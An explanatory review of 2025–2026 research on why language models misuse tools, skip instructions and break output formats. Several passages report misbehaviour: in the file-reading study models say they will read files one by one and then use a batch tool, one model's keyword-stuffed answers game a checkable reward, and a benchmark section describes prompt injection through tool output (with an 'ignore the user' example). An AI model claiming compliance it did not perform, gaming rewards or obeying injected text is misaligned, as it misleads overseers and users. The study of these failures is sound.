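A model might skip a tool because it can already answer the question. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times without tools. If any of the ten answers to a question was wrong, the researchers classed that question as needing a tool for that model. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the models used it.

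The models often called tools they didn't need. Qwen3-8B used the calculator for 1,526 problems that it had solved every time without one. But the published counts imply that the models also skipped the calculator for 24% to 75% of the problems where they needed it, and the search tool for 57% to 74% of the questions where they needed it. They can't have skipped these tools because they were able to answer without them, though they may have been overconfident.

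Whether a model overuses or skips tools also depends on the setting. Llama-3.1-8B called tools for almost everything in ToolFailBench, but in another setting it skipped the calculator for 74% of the arithmetic problems where it needed one.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model's internal computations contained information about the need for a tool. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. One probe predicted whether the model needed a tool, and another predicted whether it would call one. The first probe worked fairly well for arithmetic and less well for factual questions. In the two models that the researchers traced question by question, most of the wrong decisions came on questions where the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed but the model did the opposite.

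The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap". Just before the model writes its first token, the internal pattern that indicates a need for a tool has almost nothing in common with the pattern that predicts a tool call. A strong signal that a tool is needed may therefore barely raise the score of the token that starts a call.

When the researchers used the first probe to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's share of wrong decisions on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Because the probe then determined every decision, the 9.4% is the probe's own error rate. The result shows that the model's internal activity contains useful information about whether it needs a tool, but not that the model has anything like a belief about its own limits. In arithmetic, the probe may partly be detecting long expressions, which are harder to solve.

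*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar signal in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. Given one task that required a tool and one that didn't, the paper's probe correctly identified which required the tool 89% to 96% of the time. It did nearly as well when both tasks came from the same difficulty level, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

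Without special instructions, these models called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which needed none. Telling a model to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling it that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly reduced calls, including ones the model needed. For each call per task that this eliminated, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones. A developer who adds such a line to save money may therefore cause the model to skip lookups that the same prompt requires.

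Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool sometimes made it much less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% accuracy because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. But a short opening sentence could steer the decision well. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" and had the model continue from there. On average, this reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

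Both studies show that models are bad at judging when to call a tool, so a model left to make that decision will often choose wrongly. But the studies cover only optional calls. Neither measures how often models skip a call they have been explicitly told to make whether or not they need it to answer.

After calling a tool, a model can also rely on its memory instead of the tool's result. Among the 17 non-Llama models in ToolFailBench, the median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, by the program's labels alone. Soni suggests that models remember plausible share prices and company valuations, and sometimes use these instead of the tool's figure. The difference could also come from how easily the models could recall the particular values in the test.

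### Choosing among tools

There is less evidence about why models choose the wrong tool. Albayaydh and colleagues report that leading models choose functions comparatively well in single-turn tests, and that failures generally become more common as the set of tools grows and becomes more varied. One likely reason is that tool descriptions overlap. If an agent has both `search_orders` and `get_order_details`, either description may seem to fit a question about an order, and the prompt may not specify which tool the procedure requires.

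A model may also choose the wrong tool because that tool is more familiar. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task requires a new tool, `jokes_of_the_day`, but the model calls `search`, which returns nothing useful. Gao, Huang and colleagues think this happens because `search` appears so often in training data. The example doesn't establish that, because the model could also have chosen `search` for its description, which is broad enough to cover jokes.

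Gao and colleagues also trained models to try out unfamiliar tools before using them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way solved 66.4% of the tasks in one test, compared with 58.4% for the next best training method. The result fits their explanation, but the training also taught the model to correct its own mistakes, which could account for much of the improvement.

The number of tools may matter less than how complicated they are. In MANTRA, Gemma 4 passed 56% of its attempts at cabin-safety tasks, where it had 148 tools, but only 29% at retail tasks, where it had 16. The retail tools take an average of 2.4 arguments each, compared with 1.1 for the cabin-safety tools. However, the retail tasks also had more checks to pass, an average of 4.8 compared with 2.8, so the extra checks may have made them harder, rather than the tools.

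### Inventing a missing argument

Users often leave out information that a tool requires. If someone asks the weather assistant whether it will rain tomorrow and doesn't name a city, the assistant should ask for one. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, models tested on NoisyToolBench, which uses such incomplete and ambiguous requests, tend to invent a plausible value instead. The assistant might then call the tool with "New York", which is a valid argument but the wrong city.

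The review traces the habit to models learning by predicting the next token. This can't be the full explanation, because a model could learn to write "Which city?" in the same way. The tool's schema may also contribute. If `city` is a required field that must contain text, the model has no valid way to leave it empty or mark it as unknown. It has to skip the call to ask the user, so a prompt that requires a call every time pushes it towards guessing.

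A developer can catch some invented arguments by checking whether an order number or e-mail address in a call appears earlier in the conversation. This works less well for values that the model is supposed to convert. In some of MANTRA's airline tasks, the checks required city names such as "New York", while the tool required airport codes. An agent that correctly wrote "JFK" would have failed the check, so Anand and colleagues had to filter out these failures by hand. Models also sometimes add fields that a schema doesn't contain, which seems to depend more on their training than on the request.

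### Taking a shortcut

Agents may ignore instructions about how to do a task when a quicker method is available. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models to check 50 files one at a time but also gave them a tool that processed many at once. In 60 sessions with the default prompt, ten per model, no model read the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do so in all ten of its sessions, then used the batch tool every time. Compliance was also 0% in another 45 sessions at three different temperatures, so random sampling is not the cause.

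It is less clear how plainly the default prompt told the models to read each file individually, because the paper quotes only the words "check these files". When Shin added "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, while GPT-4o stayed at 0% and Llama 3.3 reached only 10%. Mentioning a deadline the next day also raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 0% to 100%, which is strange because a deadline is a reason to take the faster route. The models were evidently able to read the files one by one, and small changes in wording decided whether most of them did.

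Shin also compared different kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin argues that compliance follows the rewards models receive in training. People who rate answers like detailed explanations, so models learn to provide them, but the raters don't see whether a model masked personal data first. The study didn't measure those rewards, and the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Recording reasons only requires more text, while most of the other instructions require extra steps that a model can skip and still produce an answer that looks complete. The compliance rate for masking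 personal data was low even though that task offered no batch tool, which shows that models can skip steps without one.

When Shin removed the batch tool from the file-reading task, average compliance across three models, measured as the share of files each read individually, rose from 0% to about 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini reached 100%, while Llama reached 24% and may have stopped after about a quarter of the files. The result shows that Claude and GPT-4o mini had avoided individual reading because the batch tool was available. It is weaker evidence that they had become more obedient, since they no longer had another way to read the files.

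A single correction during the session also worked in all 30 cases where Shin tried it with the default prompt, but someone has to notice the problem first. Nine people who saw only the models' text tried to identify which sessions had followed the instructions, and their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions that had. The best of six judge models labelled 60% of the sessions correctly, when guessing would have given about 33%, so Shin goes too far in concluding that text alone can't reveal a gap between what a model says and what it does. The log of tool calls is still much more reliable, with an accuracy of at least 95%.

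Shin ran the study alone, on models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Is the gap inevitable?

Shin also presents a theorem that this gap is inevitable under a common kind of training, in which the reward depends only on what the model writes. The gap is the share of sessions in which a model writes that it followed the procedure, minus the share in which it did. The theorem also assumes that the user cares about what the model does and that the same text can accompany different actions.

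Suppose two models both write "I have read each file individually", followed by the same summary. One is telling the truth and the other used the batch tool:

| What the model did | Reward for its text | Says it complied | Complied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read each file | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Used the batch tool | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The proof correctly shows that a reward that depends only on the text is the same for both models. But this also means the honest model earns the highest possible reward, so the gap can be zero even if all three assumptions hold.

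The proof concludes that a gap will occur in practice only by assuming, in its last step, that a trained model will favour whichever action takes less effort. This is plausible and fits the file-reading results, but it isn't one of the stated assumptions and doesn't follow from them. The theorem therefore shows that rewarding text alone does nothing to prevent a gap, but not that such training must produce one.

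Developers also sometimes reward more than text. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave their models one reward for following the required format for reasoning and tool calls, and another for solving the task. A judge model set the second reward after examining the record of the calls. Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to training that rewards the process.

However, a reward can depend on tool calls without depending on whether the model used the prescribed method. If a model is told to read 50 files one at a time but gets full marks for a correct summary however it read them, its training gives it no incentive to follow that instruction.

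## How does training shape tool calls and obedience to instructions?

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Given "Where is my order?", it may continue with another customer's question, because lists of questions are common in that text. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to answer questions, call tools and prioritize some people's instructions over others'. Several of the failures described so far may come from what these stages reward and what they fail to penalize.

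### From text predictor to tool user

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response, and train the model to predict the response. A demonstration of tool use contains a list of tools, a request, a call in the right format, the tool's result and a final answer.

Developers then often train the model on preferences. People or a judge model compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) traces this approach to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then used its scores to train InstructGPT further. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the pairs without a reward model.

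In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a program scores them. The program might compare an answer with the known solution or check whether a tool call achieved its goal. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group:

```
advantage = (reward - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
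```

Suppose a prompt has five requirements, and four responses meet 5, 3, 3 and 1 of them. The average is 3, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and -1.4. Training makes the tokens of the best response more likely and those of the worst less likely. If all four responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if one response is tidier than the rest.

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the dominant way to train reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before they answer, is now to use demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. Some of the work it covers suggests that demonstrations supply the basic skills and reinforcement learning refines them. Other work finds that reinforcement learning can also produce solutions that the original model never reached.

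### Rewarding requirements that code can check

Pyatkin and colleagues used checkable rewards to train models to follow instructions. They took requests from a public set of demonstrations and attached up to six requirements to each, avoiding contradictory combinations. The requirements came from IFEval's list and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. An answer earned credit for each requirement it met.

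Training on prompts with up to five or six requirements worked better than training on prompts with up to three, although neither test has more than three in a prompt. For requirements that include a number, such as a sentence limit, drawing the number from a wider range than the test uses worked as well as using the test's range, and often better.

The researchers also trained the same Tülu 3 model with DPO, using the same prompts. GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7%, but on IFBench they were almost level, at 30.6% and 29.3%. DPO needed an example answer that met every requirement, and the five models that wrote the examples managed this for only 6% to 26% of the prompts. GRPO can also learn from prompts whose requirements no model fully meets.

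The best Tülu model improved greatly on both tests, and its score on IFBench's requirements about individual words rose from 7% to 48%. But it got worse at answering ordinary requests. The last column below gives its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model rates answers to such requests.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 |
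| Rewards for requirements only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 |
| Rewards for requirements and general quality | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6 |

In one sample, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The model wrote the keywords over and over in bold and never mentioned the flowers. The output received a high reward because the checks covered only the length, formatting and keyword requirements.

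To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward. An answer that earned any credit for meeting its requirements gained 1 point if a preference model rated it above a threshold and lost half a point if not. This restored most of the general quality. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval, but the model kept only about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. It trained for 1,100 steps, compared with 2,000 for a typical run in the study, so a longer run might have kept more of the gain.

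### Newer Claude models and an unfamiliar edit tool

More training can also seem to make a model worse at a particular tool. In July 2026, Ronacher reported that two new Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields when they edited files through the coding agent Pi. Pi's edit tool takes a file path and a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new one. A faulty call looked like this:

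```json
{
  "path": "notes.txt",
  "edits": [
    {"oldText": "Tuesday", "newText": "Thursday", "requireUnique": true}
  ]
}
```

The schema has no field called `requireUnique`. Ronacher saw more than a dozen such invented fields, including `matchCase`, `oldText2`, `notes` and `cost`. In the faulty calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were exactly right, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields.

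Older Anthropic models didn't do this. Neither did any of OpenAI's Codex models except possibly version 5.6, which Ronacher couldn't yet use. Ronacher also left out Anthropic's Fable, because its safety classifiers might have switched the session to Opus without notice.

The failure depended heavily on the preceding conversation. A request for one edit in a fresh session never triggered it. Ronacher reproduced it only with another developer's recorded sessions, in which the model had read files and diagnosed a problem before writing a multi-line edit. When Ronacher continued one of these sessions, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures. Ronacher doesn't give the number of runs, so the rates are rough.

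Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very similar. If the training harness discards unknown fields, as Claude Code does, a call with a stray field completes the task and earns the same reward as a clean one, so training does not discourage the stray field.

A forgiving harness would explain why the habit survives training, but not where it comes from. Ronacher suggests it comes from Claude Code's edit tool, which takes a path, an old string, a new string and an optional `replace_all` setting. A model used to this tool may tend to add another field after the new text. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model makes up a different name each time. The invented fields do appear at exactly that point, where the model has finished a long `newText` and must either close the object or continue it.

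Other explanations are possible. For example, Pi's format requires the model to write long passages of code inside a nested list, which is harder than filling in a few separate fields. The hypothesis also doesn't obviously predict that removing old reasoning would halve the failures.

Anthropic could test the first part by training two copies of the same model, one in a harness that rejects unknown fields and one in a harness that discards them, and giving both copies Pi's tool. Anyone with the recorded sessions could test the second part by changing the tool. If familiarity is the cause, the model should rarely invent fields when the tool has the same shape and field names as Claude Code's. If the model also invents fields in equally long and nested tools unrelated to editing, familiarity with edit tools can't be the main cause.

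OpenAI also says it trains its models to use a particular edit tool, `apply_patch`. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about language models, asks whether independent coding agents should therefore include several edit tools and offer each model the one it uses best. Until someone tests the hypothesis, strict mode has the best evidence of any remedy, though Anthropic rejects tool definitions too complex for strict mode.

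### Calling tools in plain text

If models do best with formats they have seen often, plain text might work better than JSON. Johnson, Pain and West (2025) tested this in *Natural Language Tools* with a method that separates choosing tools from writing the reply. A first model receives a plain list of tools, writes some brief reasoning, then writes YES or NO next to each tool's name. A parser runs the chosen tools, and a second step writes the reply.

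They compared this with the models' built-in tool calling in two settings, a music venue's customer service with seven tools and a mental-health assistant with eight. Each setting had 16 messages, some requiring no tool and some requiring several. Ten models answered each message five times with each combination of method and prompt wording, using two wordings, for a total of 6,400 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

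| Models | Built-in tool calls | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 69.1% | 87.5% |
| Five available only through their providers | 79.6% | 90.2% |
| Five with downloadable weights | 58.7% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% |

Every model scored higher with plain text than with structured calls, and plain text used 31% fewer tokens overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the downloadable models gained most because their developers had trained them less to write structured calls. That is plausible, but these models also ran on a hosting company's servers. If a parser there lost some of the structured calls, the scores would show the same pattern.

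The experiment also changed much more than the format. The plain-text prompt told the model to think first, made it consider every tool by name, and left the reply to a separate step. Any of these could have raised the score. In a better comparison, the model would do the same thinking first, then write a JSON object with a true or false value for every tool.

The results are good evidence that this procedure helps models choose tools. But none of the tools took arguments, and each conversation was a single message, so the results don't show whether plain text would prevent invented arguments or work in a long task. Plain text would be hard to use with Pi's edit tool, since the model would still have to mark exactly where each piece of code begins and ends.

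### When instructions conflict

A model may write tool calls perfectly and still follow the wrong person's instructions. If a shop's system prompt forbids refunds over £100 and a customer demands one for £300, the model can't satisfy both. Developers train models to follow the higher-ranked instruction in such conflicts, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI formalised this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. Many providers combine its top two levels, system and developer, in a single system prompt that ranks above the user's messages.

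A model should not follow instructions merely because they appear in tool output. If a web page contains the sentence "ignore the user and reply in French", the model should treat it as part of the page's text. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants such text in the hope that the model will obey it.

Models can learn an instruction hierarchy from rewards. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a training set in which Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained had to identify any conflict, refuse the conflicting part and still help with the rest.

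McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asked for something that the system prompt forbade. In others, a tool returned text with instructions that the user hadn't given. The table shows how often the higher-ranking instruction won:

| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
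| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Without a conflict, the models passed 97% to 98% of comparable tasks, so the conflicts caused most of the failures. Grok 4.20 shows that a model can resist users and still obey text from a tool. Some models' very high scores don't mean they completed the user's task, because a refusal often counted as a pass.

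How often the models obeyed rules about tools depended on the rule. When the system prompt forbade all tool calls, they obeyed only 53.2% of the time on average. They obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, and restrictions on a tool's arguments 91.5% of the time. A developer who wants no tool calls should therefore remove the tools from the request instead of relying on the model to obey.

Text from tools also interfered with required calls. When such text was meant to stop the models from taking a step that the task needed, they took the step anyway in 63.9% of cases. The models resisted dangerous-looking instructions better than harmless-looking ones, even though following a harmless-looking one can break a program that reads the output. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but kept to the right language only 45.9% of the time when the text included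 an instruction to use another.

Stronger wording often helped. Adding a sentence telling the model to ignore attempts to override the system prompt raised average obedience from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about tool output raised Grok 4.20's resistance from 31.0% to 88.9%, but left Qwen3 235B at about 5%. When McCauley and colleagues also prescribed the exact wording of the refusal, the average fell to 85.0%. Models that refused in their own words now failed, so the drop doesn't show that they broke the original rule more often.

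Smaller studies give some idea of why models differ. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), eight models were given conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for some the source made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually sided with the user, but the researchers could predict which side it would take from its internal activity. By changing that activity directly, they raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though they tried this on only one model and four conflicts.

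The judge models that supply rewards in training may also teach a model to favor the user over the system prompt when the two conflict. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested whether judges prefer the better of two answers in such conflicts. On one set of them, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing because they tended to choose the answer that pleased the user.

### Does reasoning training weaken obedience?

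Reasoning models learn mostly from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A reward for the right answer does not depend on whether the model kept to a word limit or avoided commas. Researchers disagree about whether such training makes models worse at following instructions.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three simple requirements added. The best model at following them, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 50.7% of the problems. The researchers then trained four small models on mathematics. After training with demonstrations and reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average mathematics score rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, but the share of problems on which it met every requirement fell from 16.0% to 7.6%.

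The same training lowered the scores of the other three models by only one to two points, or five to nine problems out of 420. None of the four models had followed instructions well before the training. In two of them, when trained by reinforcement learning alone, a small extra reward for using the right markers around the reasoning reversed nearly all of the loss. The experiment supports the view that training on answers alone does not improve obedience and can reduce it, though the size of the reduction varies.

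Fu and colleagues also found that models met fewer requirements when they reasoned for longer. Harder problems could explain this, since they lead to longer reasoning, but forcing one small model to keep thinking also lowered its compliance. They suspect that long reasoning puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer. Repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

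Just asking a model to think step by step can have a similar effect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *When Thinking Fails* that this lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning made models better at some things, including writing valid JSON, but worse at keeping to word limits and more likely to add helpful explanations that broke a rule.

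Other studies find that reasoning and obedience can improve together. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, teaches the model to reason first and then to follow instructions. In 90 steps, the instruction training raised the model's score on AdvancedIF by 17.4 points to 62.9%. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose by 3.2 points, and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell by only 1.2 points. The same instruction training produced smaller gains in a model that hadn't yet learned to reason, which suggests that reasoning helped the model handle complex instructions.

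Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, also improved reasoning models' instruction following without lowering their reasoning performance. *ImpRIF* (2026) found that rewarding the quality of the reasoning itself produced further gains. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that untrained reasoning often fails to help because models tend to summarise the instructions without working out what they require.

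Differences in what training rewards could explain both sets of results. Models rewarded only for correct answers may neglect other requirements, while models also rewarded for meeting those requirements can use their reasoning to do so. Models are especially likely to neglect instructions about the reasoning itself, since few rewards depend on them. *ReasonIF* (2025) told open models to reason in a certain language, format or length, and even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning passages.

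### Reasoning training and invented tool calls

The evidence that reasoning training increases invented tool calls is more worrying, because ordinary tests don't detect the change. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that needed a particular tool but withheld it. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. In both cases, the right response was to say that the tool was missing.

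They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use tools, once with a passage of reasoning before each call and once without:

| Training | Invented a tool when it had none | Misused or invented a tool when it had an irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |

The reasoning model's IFEval score fell only slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on a test of multi-turn tool calls rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. By those measures, a developer would have considered the training a success. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also increased the inventions, even though the problems involved no tools.

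Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning matters most. But the model trained with reasoning also learned the training task far better than the other model, so it may simply have picked up a stronger habit of calling tools. In the version with an irrelevant tool, the prompt also told reasoning models to think and then make function calls, which may have encouraged them to call a tool.

The effect was much smaller in newer models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. With no tools available, Qwen3-32B invented one 5.1% of the time without reasoning and 8.8% of the time with it. With an irrelevant tool, the rates were 46.6% and 50.7%. Reasoning therefore seems to worsen a problem these models already had.

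Telling the trained Qwen2.5 model not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped, reducing the rate at which it invented tools from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO on pairs of honest and invented responses reduced the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on the tool-use task it had trained on fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but they tested only two remedies on one small model, which isn't enough to show that. They didn't try adding requests with missing tools to the reinforcement learning and rewarding the model for saying it couldn't help.

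## Why does the format vary when the prompt asks for JSON and shows examples?

Habits from training also affect the JSON that a model writes as its final answer. In the Boston example, that answer should be `{"celsius": 4, "raining": true}` and nothing else. But the model has learned from weather reports, chat answers and JSON files in many other layouts, and these make other continuations likely too:

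| Departure | Sample | Why it is a likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence before the JSON | `Here is the weather: {"celsius": 4, "raining": true}` | Chat answers often open with a sentence |
| Code fence | Three backticks and the word `json`, then the object, then three more backticks | Chat answers and online guides often display code this way |
| Renamed key | `{"temperature": 4, "raining": true}` | It is a more common name for the field |
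| Missing key | `{"celsius": 4}` | A closing brace is plausible after any complete value |
| Number as a string | `{"celsius": "4", "raining": true}` | Many JSON files put numbers in quotation marks |
| Extra field | `{"celsius": 4, "raining": true, "city": "Boston"}` | Weather records usually name the place |
| Truncated object | `{"celsius": 4, "rai` | Usually it isn't: the answer reached its length limit |

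The reasons in the last column are plausible, but nobody has measured them one by one.

A strict parser rejects an answer that has an extra sentence, has a code fence or is cut off, because the answer as a whole isn't valid JSON. The other four samples are valid JSON, so they cause an error only if the harness checks them against the schema. If it doesn't, a program might treat a missing `raining` field as false and report a dry day.

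### How small probabilities add up

Suppose the first token of the answer is an opening brace with probability 0.93, a code fence with probability 0.05 and a word such as "Here" with probability 0.02. A strict parser will then reject 7% of sampled answers because of the first token alone.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces that 7% to about 0.3%, and greedy decoding eliminates it. Both methods work only if the brace is the most likely token. If the fence has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding produces it every time, up from 60% of the time when sampling at temperature 1.

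Other features of the format can go wrong later. Suppose an answer must have no text around the object, the right key names, the right types, no extra fields and a proper end. If each requirement is met 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 90% of answers (0.98⁵) will pass.

Real departures from the format probably aren't independent, since a model that opens with a sentence may also put the JSON in a code fence. If they all occurred in the same answers, 98% of answers would pass.

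### Correct answers that a program can't read

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured how often formatting errors make correct answers unusable. They tested three small open models and GPT-4o on 1,319 school-level maths problems. A plain prompt told the models to solve each problem step by step and return a JSON object with the keys "reasoning" and "answer". They counted an answer as usable only if it was correct and the whole response was valid JSON with both keys.

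| Model | Usable answers, plain prompt | Usable answers, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% |

Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero because they put every object in a code fence. All the models ran at temperature zero, so a fence that was only slightly more likely than a brace could have appeared every time. GPT-4o's result shows that the problem isn't confined to small models. The paper also reports 0% for all four models without a system prompt, which is unsurprising because nothing then told them to write JSON.

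The optimised prompts came from AloLab, a program that starts with the plain prompt and repeats these steps:

1. The target model answers 150 practice problems.
2. A program checks each answer for valid JSON and the correct result.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the responses and lists the recurring failures.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites the prompt to prevent them.

After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the prompt that did best on 100 other problems. For Gemma, the important change was a rule to output only a raw JSON object, with no code blocks or extra text. One rewrite raised Gemma's score on those 100 problems from 0% to about 80%.

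The results depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. When the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku did it, Llama's average fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%. Telling the rewriter which model it was writing for made almost no difference, so it seems to have got the information it needed from the failed answers.

A few lines of code would have worked just as well for Gemma and GPT-4o. When the researchers extracted the answers from inside the fences, 88.4% of Gemma's and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were correct, slightly more than with the optimised prompts. Galeone and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted Gemma's fences without seeing its output. But fences are a familiar problem, and Jiang, Yang and colleagues had already banned them in the standard prompt for *StructEval* (2025), a test of structured output. A plain prompt with the same ban would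 have been a fairer comparison.

The paper also compares AloLab with constrained decoding, which produced usable answers 15% to 52% of the time and took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as an ordinary request. However, the prompts in that comparison no longer described the format, so the models had no instructions on what the fields should contain.

### When the instruction causes the fault

AloLab was more useful on a harder set of competition problems, where the plain prompt caused errors. That prompt included a suggestion to write answers in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics that uses many backslashes. In JSON, a backslash begins an escape code, so a model has to double each backslash in the LaTeX. If it writes `\sqrt` with a single backslash, the parser rejects the whole object because `\s` isn't a valid code. If it writes `\frac`, the parser accepts the object because `\f` is a valid code, but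 reads `\frac` as an invisible control character followed by "rac".

One of AloLab's rewrites told Llama to avoid LaTeX and write fractions as `3/4` and roots as `sqrt(5)`. The share of valid responses rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and the share of usable answers from 8.5% to 39.0%. These figures imply that 18% of valid responses were correct before the change and 50% after. Much of the gain therefore came from responses that a parser could already read. Silent changes like the one to `\frac` may explain part of that gain.

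### What examples convey

Instead of adding rules, a developer can show the model what the output should look like. The weather prompt might include two few-shot examples:

| Weather report | Output |
|---|---|
| Dry in Paris, 12 degrees | `{"celsius": 12, "raining": false}` |
| Heavy rain in Oslo, 6 degrees | `{"celsius": 6, "raining": true}` |

The examples in the prompt show the key names, their order, the types and the usual length. The example outputs also start with a brace, which should make the model more likely to start its own output with one. In AgentIF, models met requirements shown by example more often than requirements stated in words.

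But the examples don't cover a report that gives no temperature. The model could reasonably write `null`, leave out `celsius`, or put 0 or "unknown". The examples also don't show whether snow counts as rain or whether to round 5.5 degrees. A written rule would settle these questions, and one example of each unusual case might too, but ten more examples from ordinary days would not.

Models can also copy the content of examples. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of whether models can analyse measurements from physics, reports that in early trials models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of working out their own. In the final test, no correct answer matches one from an earlier example, so copying can't earn marks. In the weather prompt, two rainy examples would show the format as well as one rainy and one dry, but they might make the model more likely to write `true` on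 a dry day.

Putting examples in the prompt became popular with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. According to the review *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), research from 2023 found that the large models of the time followed even incorrect examples, while small models mostly ignored examples that contradicted what they had already learned. The review therefore warns that large models will reproduce any errors in the examples. A developer who accidentally writes the string `"12"` in one example and the number `12` in another has shown the model that both are acceptable.

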